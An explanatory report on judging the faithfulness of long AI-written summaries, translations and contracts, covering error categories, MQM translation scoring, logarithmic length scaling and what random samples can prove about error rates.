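# Evaluating the Faithfulness of AI Outputs Too Long for People to Check in Full

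## What faithfulness means and why long texts cannot be checked in full

A text is faithful when it says only what its source supports and, where the task requires it, leaves out nothing that matters. The source is whatever the text should be checked against, such as the book for a summary, the original for a translation, or the instructions, agreed terms and law for a contract. Translators have always had to think about faithfulness, but it became a problem for many more people once language models, the AI systems that write text, began to summarize whole books, translate hundreds of pages and draft long agreements in minutes. Someone who relies on such a text usually doesn't have time to compare all of it with the source, and has to decide how far to trust it from partial checks.

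### Faithful, true, fluent, useful

Faithfulness is different from truth. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the FDA rejected it is both unfaithful and false. If the article never names the manufacturer and the summary adds that Merck made the vaccine, the addition is true but unfaithful, because the article doesn't support it. A model that fills such gaps from memory will sometimes fill them wrongly. A faithful summary can also be false. If the article had misprinted the year as 2009, a faithful summary would repeat 2009. The International Civil Service Commission sets job standards for UN staff, and its *Job Classification Manual* lists reporting possible errors in an original to its editor and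 author among translators' tasks, but not silently correcting them.

The border is unclear in practice. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a news story reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A summary said that Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers can infer this from the story only if they know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket. Ding and colleagues define their categories formally, using D for the source document, E for outside knowledge and s for a sentence of the summary. The source supports s if D implies s, and contradicts it if D implies not-s. If D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do, the sentence is "Out-Dependent". Any other sentence is fabricated.

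The Merck sentence falls in the same class as the green jacket sentence, although it adds a new fact and the jacket sentence only interprets an old one. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes instructions for an automatic checker that would fail both, since they accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. In a set of 412 summaries, about 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, were plainly unfaithful, while about 9% of sentences across all the models were Out-Dependent. Two evaluators could report error rates that differ by a factor of two even if they disagree only about whether sentences like the green jacket one count as errors.

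Fluency does not show that a text is faithful. The American Translators Association's *revision and its kin* warns that a well-written text can contain mistranslations that fit smoothly with everything around them. Mossop (2007), in *Empirical studies of revision*, describes an experiment by Louise Brunette and two colleagues in which professional translators revised the same texts twice, first against the original and a few days later from the translation alone. Those working into French still failed to make 727 needed corrections when they had the original in front of them. The number rose to 890 when they read only the translation, even though they had seen the originals days earlier.

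As for usefulness, a faithful translation of a badly written manual leaves the reader with a badly written manual.

### Additions, distortions and omissions

A reviewer can point to some errors in the output itself. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) sets out the usual terms: an "intrinsic" hallucination, or distortion, contradicts the source, and an "extrinsic" one, or addition, includes something the source does not support. To find either kind, the reviewer can go through the output sentence by sentence and check each one against the source.

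That procedure never finds an omission, because a missing paragraph leaves nothing to mark and every remaining sentence may be faithful. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the source and ask whether each passage should appear in the output. Nearly every passage should appear in a translation, so under the ICSC's standard, staff compare a translation with the original for completeness as well as accuracy. A summary should leave out nearly all of them, so the reviewer must first decide what matters, and reasonable readers will disagree about that.

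Omissions also go unnoticed because people tell checkers to ignore them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt of an automatic checker in production use for AI-written clinical notes. The model was instructed that information in the consultation transcript but missing from the note was not an error and must not be flagged. A note that left out a patient's allergy could therefore have received a clean score.

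### Where the evidence for a sentence lies

Someone reviewing a translation knows roughly where to find the source of each sentence. Even though translators split and merge sentences, the source for page 212 is at about page 212 of the original. Reviewers still need to consider context. Mossop reports a study by Alexander Künzli in which only one of ten professional translators correctly revised a problem term in a technical text. That translator noticed that the term was a synonym for another used earlier in the same sentence. The others looked it up in term banks and on Google.

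A sentence in a book summary may have no single passage to check it against. "The narrator gradually stops trusting her brother" may rest on a dozen scenes in different chapters, none of which says it outright. In *FABLES*, a study of book summaries by Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), one reader remarked that for claims about an author's style "an accurate citation would be the whole book". Negative claims are even harder to check. Confirming that two characters never meet again means reading to the end, because a single overlooked page could refute it.

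With a contract, it is unclear even what counts as the source. A reviewer checking a clause that caps a supplier's liability at the fees paid over the past twelve months has to compare it with the client's instructions and whatever the parties agreed by email. The reviewer also has to check it against other clauses, since one defines "fees" and another may promise an unlimited indemnity. The draft must be faithful to the law as well, so faithfulness and truth partly overlap. In England, for instance, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The draft may also omit a whole clause, which the reviewer will notice only by knowing what a contract of that kind should contain.

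### What a full check costs

A 300-page translation has 99,000 words at 330 words a page, the usual standard in the United Nations' *Workload Standards and Actual Output Levels of Conference Services Staff* (1997), and the original has about as many. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. Reading both texts at that speed would take almost 14 hours, not counting any time spent comparing them.

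Professionals take longer. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analyzed records covering 90 million words from one translation company. When a second linguist revised machine translation that another linguist had already corrected, the middle half of jobs proceeded at 1,990 to 5,540 words an hour. A careful check would probably be slower, because the software stopped timing after two idle minutes, which excluded longer research, and most of the texts were marketing copy.

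The UN expects a slower pace. In *Ovcharenko et al. Kutner et al. v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (United Nations Dispute Tribunal, 2023), staff contesting higher quotas explained that a revised page counts as 0.42 of a translated page, and that the daily norm was 5 translated pages, later raised to 5.8. That equals about 12 to 14 revised pages a day. The work includes fixing the language as well as checking the meaning.

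| Task | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 300-page translation, both texts read once | 238 words a minute (Brysbaert) | about 14 hours |
| The same translation, revised at a company's pace | 1,990–5,540 words an hour (Terribile) | 18–50 hours |
| The same translation, revised at the UN's pace | 12–14 pages a day (United Nations Dispute Tribunal) | 22–25 working days |
| One-page summary of a 300-page book, book read once | 238 words a minute (Brysbaert) | about 7 hours |

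The summary in the last row takes less than a minute and a half to read, but checking it properly requires knowing the book, which takes about seven hours to read for an average reader and between five and a half and nine and a half for most adults. Per page of output, checking the summary requires about seven hours of reading, compared with under three minutes for the translation. A short output can be checked quickly only if its source is also short or the reviewer already knows it. Even reviewers who know the source can take a long time. Kim and colleagues hired people who had already read the books, and each needed about 11 hours to check five summaries.

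Spending more time does not guarantee a better check, either. Mossop describes another of Künzli's studies, in which ten translators revised a legal text. The two who spent the most time produced the two best versions, but the next two slowest made the draft worse.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Any reviewer, human or automatic, makes two kinds of mistake, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real errors it finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct passages it wrongly marks as errors. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer that flags every sentence has a perfect detection rate.

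False alarms create a lot of extra work when a text is long. Suppose the 300-page translation has 5,000 sentences, 100 of them wrong, and a checker has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It finds 80 of the errors and misses 20. It also flags 245 of the 4,900 correct sentences, so about three out of four flags are false. A person has to review all 325 flagged sentences to tell which ones are actually wrong.

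Both numbers can also differ by type of error. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model on reviewing short answer keys, some with two wrong entries added and others with two correct entries deleted. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries. The two smaller models recovered only 10% and 15% of the deleted entries. The largest recovered 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported entries per key when reviewing keys with no errors, which looks more like guessing than finding what was missing. These models are small by current standards and a short answer key is very different from a book, so the exact figures will not carry over, but they show why a detection rate that pools additions and omissions can mislead.

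### Four responses

One response is to check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. This suits translation, where the reviewer can compare each sampled sentence with the matching source sentence. It saves much less work on a book summary, because checking one sentence may require reading most of the book. A sample of output sentences also cannot reveal omissions. To find those, the reviewer has to sample passages from the source and look for their content in the output.

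Another approach is to split the text into small units, such as single claims, and check each separately. This makes each judgment easier and lets several people share the work, but finding the evidence is still slow. Ding and colleagues observed that their annotators spent the most time locating the relevant passage, and they built a tool that highlights likely passages automatically. Checking units separately can also miss contradictions between them, such as two contract clauses that each look fine alone but conflict with each other.

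An automatic checker can go through every sentence at little cost. The reliability of its verdict depends on how often it catches unfaithful sentences and how often it wrongly flags faithful ones in the kind of text being checked, and on whether anyone asked it to look for omissions.

The remaining option is to have AI help the human reviewer, who keeps the final say. This is part of a wider research program called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. With long texts the problem is often easier, because the reviewer has the skill and lacks only the time. In the simplest proposed method, the reviewer questions a model. In debate, a model argues both for and against an answer and a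 person judges. In other methods, a model criticizes a piece of work and the person weighs the criticism. In all of them, the helper is also an AI system and may be wrong.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early test that closely resembles the long-text problem. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words. To read it all in that time, they would have had to read 1,000 words a minute. According to research that Brysbaert cites, understanding collapses above about that speed. When they could question an unreliable AI assistant, participants scored much higher than they did alone, and about ten percentage points higher than the assistant did by itself. Only five people took part, and the researchers left out one who had scored 89% without help, compared with 49% for the others.

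### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing every error in the text, and nobody knows that for a long text. Each kind of evidence deals with this problem differently. Professional standards, such as the translation industry's Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), show how experts name errors and weigh their severity, but a list of categories cannot show how many errors a text contains. Sampling theory can be used to calculate exactly how much is proved by a sample in which the reviewer found no errors, provided that the reviewer catches every error in it. Agreement studies give reason to doubt that condition, because when experts working separately mark different passages, they cannot all be right. Even when they agree, they may all have missed the same errors.

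Annotation studies of long texts come closest to real use, and their error counts are best read as the number of errors careful readers found. Benchmarks for automatic checkers use errors that researchers have labeled or planted, so they can measure detection and false alarm rates, though often on short texts and sometimes with artificial errors. Experiments that give only some reviewers AI help can show whether the help changed the results, for the people and time limits tested. Court records of faulty legal drafts prove that unfaithful text gets past working lawyers, but they can't be used to measure how often this happens because they omit drafts whose errors nobody noticed.

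## Professional standards: error categories and scores from translation

Long before language models, translation companies were trying to grade texts that their clients couldn't read. Their main system today, MQM, gives each error a category and a severity, then turns the errors into a score. Researchers use it too, and the organizers of the main annual competition for machine translation systems have judged entries with it since 2021.

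### How the industry got a shared standard

Lommel (2018), in *Metrics for Translation Quality Assessment*, describes a dispute from the mid-1990s. An American translation company sent a Korean translation of a manual to an outside reviewer, who called it unusable and wanted it redone from scratch. The company asked another reviewer, who called it excellent. Korean marks formality in its grammar, and the first reviewer had wanted a more formal level. Reviewers at the time rarely worked from written criteria, so clients had no way to settle such arguments.

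Two schemes from the 1990s tried to fix this by having reviewers count errors. SAE International, an engineering standards body, wrote SAE J2450 for car service manuals, with six error types and two levels of severity. General Motors applied it to 5% of its texts and reported better quality at lower cost. The Localization Industry Standards Association (LISA) released the LISA QA Model for software and its documentation, with severities worth 1, 5 and 10 penalty points. It had either 18 or 21 categories, because the model's own program and documentation listed different numbers. Under both schemes, reviewers still disagreed about whether something was an error or how serious it was. Companies also used J2450 for marketing copy, although the standard covered only service manuals.

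After LISA closed in 2011, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence built MQM by comparing nine existing schemes and tools. Together these listed 145 types of error, but only 23 appeared in more than one scheme, and only one, failure to follow the agreed terminology, appeared in all nine. The developers therefore made MQM a catalogue from which users pick the error types that matter for a particular job, based on what the client and the translator agreed beforehand. If the client said that style was unimportant, the reviewer should not deduct points for clumsy sentences.

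The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took up much of this in ISO 5060, released in February 2024. Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality* reports that the work took four years and that ISO aligned the main categories with MQM's. The standard covers human evaluation of both human and machine translations. Balbo's *ISO 5060:2024* points out that it is only guidance, so companies cannot be certified for following it.

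### Categories and severities

The seven top-level categories in MQM are terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions (such as grammar and spelling), style, locale conventions (such as date formats), audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Faithfulness falls mostly under accuracy. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) explains that accuracy in MQM means correspondence between the original and the translation, not factual correctness.

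Accuracy has three main subtypes: addition, omission and mistranslation, MQM's term for a distortion. Users who need more detail can divide mistranslations further, for instance into false friends and machine hallucinations. A list from the web standards body W3C also includes over-translation, where the translation is more specific than the original, and under-translation, where it is less specific.

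Severity is a separate judgment of how much harm the error does. The default penalties and definitions below come from Lommel and colleagues, and the examples for the last three levels come from Lommel (2018).

| Severity | Points | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A preference, or not the translator's fault | The client changes a term after delivery |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on use | "To who it may concern" |
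| Major | 5 | Seriously affects understanding or use | A book on insects renders the Italian *ape* (bee) as "monkey" |
| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | A centrifuge's weight limit changes from 2 pounds to 2 kilograms |

The same error can be more severe in one kind of text than in another. A wrong digit in a novel may be minor, while Balbo suggests that a single wrong number in a medical translation could be critical. Clients and translation companies decide how severe an error is for each kind of text, so two companies' scores are comparable only if they made similar decisions.

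The penalties are also conventions. In 2018 Lommel gave MQM's defaults as 1, 10 and 100, chosen because experts thought LISA's values were too close together. Research campaigns use their own values. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) deducts 0.1 points for minor punctuation errors, 1 for other minor errors, 5 for major errors and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyze. It has no critical level. For critical errors, *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) deducts 10 points, *FairQE* (2026) deducts 15, and *LQM* (2026) keeps the 25-point penalty.

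*Error Span Annotation* (2024) provides some evidence for the 5. Annotators marked errors in a translation and also gave it an overall score. The researchers found that they could best reproduce the overall scores by counting a major error 4.8 times as much as a minor one. Their formula covered only minor and major errors, so it provides no evidence for the 25 or any other penalty for critical errors.

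### From errors to a score

The evaluator first adds up the penalty points:

penalty points = sum of (number of errors × severity penalty × category weight)

The category weight is normally 1. A client ordering a legal translation might set it higher for accuracy than for style. The raw score then depends only on the points and the number of words checked:

raw score = 100 − 100 × (penalty points ÷ words checked)

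Suppose a 1,000-word sample has 4 minor errors, worth 1 penalty point each, and 2 major errors, worth 5 each. It gets 14 penalty points and a raw score of 98.6. Lommel and colleagues describe the raw score as the error-free portion of the text, but this is misleading because penalty points are not words. A text with more penalty points than words would have a negative score.

Raw scores also bunch up near 100, where readers can't easily tell good from bad. The calibrated score spreads them out around a pass mark. The client chooses the pass mark and how many penalty points to allow per 1,000 words, and the formula gives a text with exactly that many points a score equal to the pass mark:

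points per 1,000 words = 1,000 × (penalty points ÷ words checked)

scaling factor = (100 − pass mark) ÷ points allowed per 1,000 words

calibrated score = 100 − points per 1,000 words × scaling factor

With a pass mark of 90 and 10 points allowed, the scaling factor is 1. The sample scores 100 − 14 = 86 and fails. The result depends heavily on the allowance. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might allow 5 points per 1,000 words, while someone running a technical help forum might allow 28. With the same pass mark, the same sample would score 72 for the legal buyer and 95 for the forum.

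Clients often set these numbers by working backwards from past decisions. Lommel and colleagues quote one organization whose evaluators used to mark errors but decide whether to accept a translation on overall impression. They rejected some texts with two or three errors and accepted others with twenty. The organization calculated the average number of errors at which rejection began, tried several sets of weights to see which came closest to that threshold, and tested its choice on live translations. The resulting score predicts the evaluators' decisions and is more consistent than they were, but it reflects the harm a text would do only as far as those decisions did.

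The score also counts only the errors that the evaluator finds. If the evaluator in the example had missed one of the two major errors, the sample would have had 9 penalty points, scored 91 and passed.

A total score can also mix faithfulness with other aspects of quality. Ten spelling mistakes count as much as two major mistranslations. MQM permits a separate score based on accuracy and terminology errors, which is better for anyone interested mainly in faithfulness.

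### One critical error in a long text

A worse problem with averages is that they let long texts pass despite critical errors. Suppose a 10,000-word translation is perfect except for one critical error. It gets 25 penalty points, or 2.5 per 1,000 words, so with the same settings as before it scores 97.5 and passes easily. The same error would fail any text shorter than 2,500 words. Four critical errors in the 10,000 words would bring the score to exactly 90, which still passes, and an otherwise perfect 300-page translation of 99,000 words could pass with 39.

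Raising the penalty helps less than one might expect. The table applies the calibrated formula to the critical penalties of several schemes, again with a pass mark of 90 and 10 points allowed per 1,000 words.

| Scheme | Critical penalty | Score with one critical error in 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| LISA QA Model | 10 | 99.0 |
| *FairQE* | 15 | 98.5 |
| MQM, current default | 25 | 97.5 |
| MQM, default in 2018 | 100 | 90.0 |

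All four pass, which is hard to reconcile with the standards' own definitions. Under ISO 5060 (*Translation services*), a minor error does not prevent a translation from fulfilling its purpose, a major error can, and a critical error does. A translation with a critical error has therefore failed by definition, whatever its average.

The usual remedy is a separate rule that a single critical error automatically means a fail, which Lommel and colleagues note is used in many systems. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) rated language models' translations of two works by the ancient physician Galen with and without this rule. One was a technical text that nobody had translated before, and its hardest passages contained 86% of its critical errors. When the researchers set those passages aside, the 21 remaining translations of the technical text still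 contained 8 critical errors, more per translation than the other work had. The average scores for the two works were similar, so a reader who saw only the averages would not have known that the translations of the technical text were less safe to rely on.

An automatic fail is most useful for decisions about a supplier or a system. When someone needs to use the text, it is often simpler to correct the error without scoring the text. The MQM tutorial *Preliminary Stage* similarly notes that a linguist can edit the text without annotating it if the aim is to fix errors. The rule also depends on someone noticing the critical error, which a reviewer who reads only a sample may never reach.

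### Why long texts need a different scale

Both formulas are linear, so they allow twice as many errors in a text twice as long. From 2020, a large organization that buys translations asked its evaluators to report when the score didn't match their own impression. Lommel and colleagues quote its finding that scores were too harsh on very short samples and too lenient on very long ones. The evaluators thought one major mistranslation was enough to fail a one-page sample. Proportional scoring would have tolerated about seven in a seven-page sample, but the evaluators wanted to fail it at three or four.

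In *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025) asked quality managers at three large institutions how many minor errors would be acceptable in samples of 1 to 20 pages. They presented the lengths in random order and told the managers to answer by intuition, without calculating. The answers from one institution were one error per page up to five pages, then 6 errors in seven pages, 7 in ten and only 8 in twenty.

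They propose replacing the fixed allowance with a logarithmic curve:

E(x) = a × ln(1 + bx)

Here E(x) is the number of penalty points allowed in a text of x words, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that each client sets from two or more judgments. A client who would accept 2 points in 250 words and 5 points in 1,000 gets a = 3.688 and b = 0.00288. With those values, the two methods allow the following numbers of points:

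| Words | Linear: 5 per 1,000 words | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 99,000 | 495 | 20.9 |

Linear and logarithmic scoring stay within 20% of each other only between 579 and 1,460 words, so a linear score is safe only near the length the client set it for. Gladkoff and colleagues report that a 5,000-word English-to-German marketing translation with 23 minor errors passed under linear scoring, but expert reviewers rejected it. The logarithmic model, with that client's settings, allowed only 16 minor errors.

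Other organizations avoid the problem by fixing the length. One company that Gladkoff and colleagues mention evaluates only samples of 1,000 words. The American Translators Association's certification exam uses passages of about 250 words, so its graders can simply add up error points. *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* describes an older version of the exam's scheme, which failed anyone with more than 18 points.

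The evidence fairly consistently shows that evaluators become stricter per page as texts get longer, but there is little evidence for this exact curve. For the institution whose answers appear above, the logarithmic curve explained about 95% of the variation, while a proportional line explained only 4%. A straight line that doesn't have to start at zero would explain about 78%. All these figures are based on seven answers. The managers were also describing what they would do, and nobody observed them judging real texts. The longest sample in the survey was about 5,000 words, so the table's last row, the 300-page book, is a large extrapolation. Gladkoff and colleagues leave open whether a different curve would suit books.

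The explanation is unsettled too. Lommel and colleagues attribute the effect to priming, in which readers who have seen a few errors become more alert to the next one. Gladkoff and colleagues draw an analogy with the psychology of perception, where each further increase in a stimulus has less effect than the last. By itself, this seems to suggest the opposite result, because readers who mind each new error less should tolerate more of them in a long text. Gladkoff and colleagues also propose that repeated interruptions wear readers down, an explanation that fits the survey better.

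Evaluators who use the curve still need a rule about critical errors. If the client allows 10 points per 1,000 words and keeps the same b, the allowance for 10,000 words is 25.04 points. One critical error adds 25 points, so a text of that length with no other errors would pass with a score of 90.01.

### Summaries and legal drafts

Gladkoff and colleagues suggest that their model could also apply to summaries and other AI-written text, but say this is still a hypothesis. Even within translation, there is reason for caution. Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues developed a separate set of categories for Asian languages because existing ones leaned towards European languages (*Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, 2024), and moving to another task is a bigger step. The table shows a trial of the categories on all three.

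| Translation | Book summary | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation: "2 pounds" becomes "2 kilograms" | Same category: the wrong character confesses | Same category: the liability cap is 24 months' fees, but the parties agreed on 12 |
| Addition: a warning that the original lacks | Same category: a motive that the book never gives | Same category: a non-compete clause that nobody agreed to |
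| Omission: nearly any skipped sentence | Needs a new test: the ending probably matters, a minor character may not | Needs a new test: a term the client requested, or a clause the law requires |
| Terminology: two words for one machine part | Same category, usually harmless: two names for one character | Same category, often serious: "fees" in one clause and "charges" in another |
| Audience appropriateness: a manual for Germany describes American wiring | Same category: a reference that only people who know the book would understand | Same category, often serious: a clause that is valid in New York but void in England |
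| Rarely a problem: the translation keeps the original's proportions | No category: half the summary is about a minor subplot | No category: two clauses contradict each other |
| Mistranslation: a wrong page reference | No category: two true sentences, side by side, wrongly suggest that one event caused the other | No good category: clause 9 refers to clause 14.2, which no longer exists |

MQM's mistranslation and addition categories work well for AI outputs, because the reviewer can still mark a passage and compare it with a source. But reviewers can't apply its omission category to a summary or a contract without a list of required content, which MQM doesn't provide.

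The wiring example comes from Lommel, who describes an American text in which ground wires are bare copper. An accurate German translation would still mislead electricians in Germany, where ground wires have striped insulation. An earlier version of MQM had a separate category, verity, for content that doesn't fit the place where it will be used, and Lommel notes that such errors are common in legal texts. Looking for them is a large part of checking a draft contract, since the draft must also be faithful to the law.

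Misleading emphasis is harder to record because every sentence in the summary can be accurate, leaving the reviewer no error span to mark. With contradictory clauses, the error lies in two spans at once. A reviewer could file the broken cross-reference under design and markup, along with dead links, but that would put a termination right that may not work in the same category as a formatting fault. New categories could cover all of these, and MQM's developers expected users to adapt the catalogue, but reviewers would still have to agree on when emphasis becomes misleading.

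The scores transfer less well than the categories. MQM usually calculates penalties per word of the original, which makes little difference for a translation because both texts are about the same length. But a one-page summary of a 99,000-word book could have a critical error in each of its 20 sentences and still pass. Those errors would total 500 penalty points, or about 5 per 1,000 words of the book. With 10 points allowed per 1,000 words and a pass mark of 90, the summary would score 95. If penalties were calculated on the summary's own 330 words instead, a single major error would lower the score to about 85 and fail it. Neither method accounts for how much of the book the summary should have covered.

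For contracts, the instructions and the law have no useful word count, so the evaluator would have to use the length of the draft. A 40-page contract of 13,200 words whose only error is a critically wrong liability cap would score 98, while two pages containing the same cap would score 62. A drafter could raise the score by adding correct boilerplate, unless the evaluator scores each clause by its worst error.

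## Statistical evidence: what reading a sample can show

An MQM score describes only the words the evaluator read, which in a long text are usually a sample. People who rely on the score also want to know about the rest. Factories have long used statistics to judge large batches of parts from samples. The same methods work well for estimating how many errors a translation contains, but they are much less useful for checking a summary or finding a single disastrous mistake.

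### Accepting or rejecting a batch

In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws items at random from a batch, counts the faulty ones, and accepts the batch if there are no more than an agreed number. The first part of the international standard, ISO 2859, covers a steady stream of batches from one producer. The second part covers single batches, which is closer to the position of someone with one translated book. Lommel and colleagues note that these methods give two risks, that of rejecting a good batch and that of accepting a bad one, instead of a quality score.

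The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. Buyer and seller have to agree on what counts as good and bad. Suppose a translation has 6,000 segments, usually single sentences. The client would be content if 6 segments contained a serious error but couldn't use the translation if 60 did. The table shows both risks under three rules, assuming that the reviewer notices every serious error in the sample.

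| Rule | Producer's risk: rejecting a translation with 6 errors | Consumer's risk: accepting a translation with 60 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Read 300 segments, accept if none has a serious error | 27% | 5% |
| Read 300, accept if at most 1 has | 3% | 19% |
| Read 600, accept if at most 2 have | 2% | 5% |

Requiring a sample of 300 to have no errors protects the client well, but it also fails more than a quarter of good translations. Allowing one error would pass most of those, but also almost one in five bad translations. The client can lower both risks only by paying for more reading.

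A client who rejects an AI translation can generate a new one within minutes and test again. If every draft contains 60 serious errors, a client using the rule that tolerates one error will more likely than not have accepted a draft by the fourth attempt. A pass on the fourth attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first, and anyone relying on the result should ask how many drafts failed before it.

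### What a clean sample proves

Often the reviewer finds nothing serious, and the client wants to know how bad the whole text could still be. Let p be the share of segments with a serious error and n the number of segments that the reviewer picks at random. Each one is clean with probability 1 − p, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

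(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a reader checks 300 of the 6,000 segments and finds no serious error, up to 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, of all segments could still contain one, which is 60 segments. An exact calculation for a text of this length gives 58.

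The bound depends on the number of segments read and hardly at all on the length of the text. For a 60,000-segment encyclopedia, finding no errors in a sample of 300 segments would also indicate an error rate of at most about 1%, but a 1% rate would mean 600 errors.

Some authors give slightly higher bounds. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) calculates that finding nothing in a sample of 1,600 documents still allows a rate of up to 0.23%, while the rule of three gives 0.19%. The paper uses a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 in the formula with about 3.7.

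The upper bound rises quickly if the sample contains errors. With one serious error in 300 segments, the estimated total for the whole text is 20, and the upper bound is 95. With two, the estimate is 40 and the upper bound is about 126.

All of this assumes that the reviewer catches every serious error in the sample. If the error rate is p and the reviewer's detection rate is d, the chance of finding an error in a given segment is p × d, and the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). A reviewer who catches half of the errors and finds none in 300 segments has shown only that the error rate is below 2%, or 120 errors in the 6,000-segment translation. Agreement studies suggest that real detection rates are well below 100%. Even if the same reviewer read all 6,000 segments and found nothing, the text could still contain 4 serious errors at 95% confidence, and more if the reviewer never notices some kinds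 of error.

### Why samples rarely find a single fatal error

A random sample of 300 segments is 5% of the translation, so if only one segment states a lethal dose, the reviewer has a 95% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of reading that segment, the reviewer has to read 95% of the text. The odds improve slowly with more fatal errors. A 5% sample has a better than even chance of including at least one only if the translation contains 14 or more, scattered at random.

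This makes sampling useful for comparing two translation systems or deciding whether a text needs full revision, but poorly suited to approving a text in which one error would be intolerable. Grossman and Cormack use cancer diagnoses to illustrate the problem. About 617 Canadians are diagnosed with cancer on any given day, so a survey of 2,400 people would probably find nobody diagnosed that day. That result would show only that the national number was below 57,000, which is more than 90 times the true figure.

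People often overlook this because they misread the margin of error. In e-discovery, the search for relevant electronic documents in lawsuits, practitioners commonly sample about 2,400 documents "for a 2% margin of error". Grossman and Cormack explain that the 2% refers to the whole collection. If only 2% of the collection is relevant, the margin is as large as the quantity being estimated.

A published guide, EDRM's *Application of Sampling to E-Discovery Search Result Evaluation*, contains this mistake. In its example, reviewers find 4 relevant documents in a sample of 2,488 from a collection of 995,000. The best estimate for the whole collection is 1,600 relevant documents, and the guide gives a range of 1,520 to 1,680, which is 5% either way. A proper binomial interval runs from about 440 to 4,100. Someone checking a translation would make the same mistake if they found 4 errors in a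 sample, scaled that up to the whole translation, and reported the total as accurate to within 5%.

### Errors that come in clusters

The formulas so far also assume that reading one segment reveals nothing about the next. Lommel and colleagues say this is not generally true of translations. Errors are more common in some parts of a text than in others, and one error can cause more. A translator who misunderstands a term in chapter 7 may get it wrong throughout the chapter, and a badly scanned page can cause errors in twenty consecutive sentences.

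Clustering does little harm when the reviewer picks single segments from all over the text. But reviewers usually prefer to read continuous passages, and then neighboring segments partly repeat the same information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of segments in each passage, and ρ measures how alike segments in the same passage are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than segments picked at random, and 1 if the segments in each passage are either all correct or all wrong. The effective sample size is the number of segments read divided by the design effect.

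Suppose the reviewer reads 300 segments in 15 passages of 20, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 300 segments provide about as much information as 103 segments picked one by one. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 2.9% on the error rate, or 174 serious errors in the translation, compared with 60 if all 300 segments had been picked one by one.

The size of ρ for real translations is less certain. Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) provide indirect evidence in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*. They took news translations that professionals had already scored in full with MQM, drew thousands of samples, and compared each sample's average with the true average. Spreading the sample evenly across documents reduced the average error from 0.171 to 0.158 points for English to German, and from 0.290 to 0.250 for Chinese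 to English. These reductions suggest a ρ of very roughly 0.15 and 0.25, respectively, for segments of the same news article. At 0.15, the 300 segments above would give only as much information as 78 independent ones. A single book by one author, translated by one system, may vary less than a collection of separate news articles, so its ρ could be lower.

### How large a sample an MQM score needs

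The MQM Council, the volunteer group that develops MQM, divides samples into three ranges by length. In the Council's 2024 paper, Lommel and colleagues assign samples below about 250 words to statistical quality control, the family of methods that includes ISO 2859, unless the sample covers the whole text. Ordinary MQM scoring works from about 300 words. Above about 5,000 words, evaluators become stricter per page, so the Council recommends the logarithmic curve. These boundaries are not firm, since a chart in the same paper starts the middle range at 500 words, and a later paper on the curve by Gladkoff and colleagues puts the limits at about 250 and 3,000 words.

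The 2024 paper also cites an earlier finding that a stable rating needs more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. That is more than ten times the 300 words that are supposedly enough.

The finding comes from Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)*. They began with a good translation in which 7% of sentences contain an error, assumed that errors fall independently, and calculated the margin of error from the standard formula:

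margin at 95% confidence = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| Sentences read | Approximate words | Estimated share of sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 300 | 7% ± 12 points |
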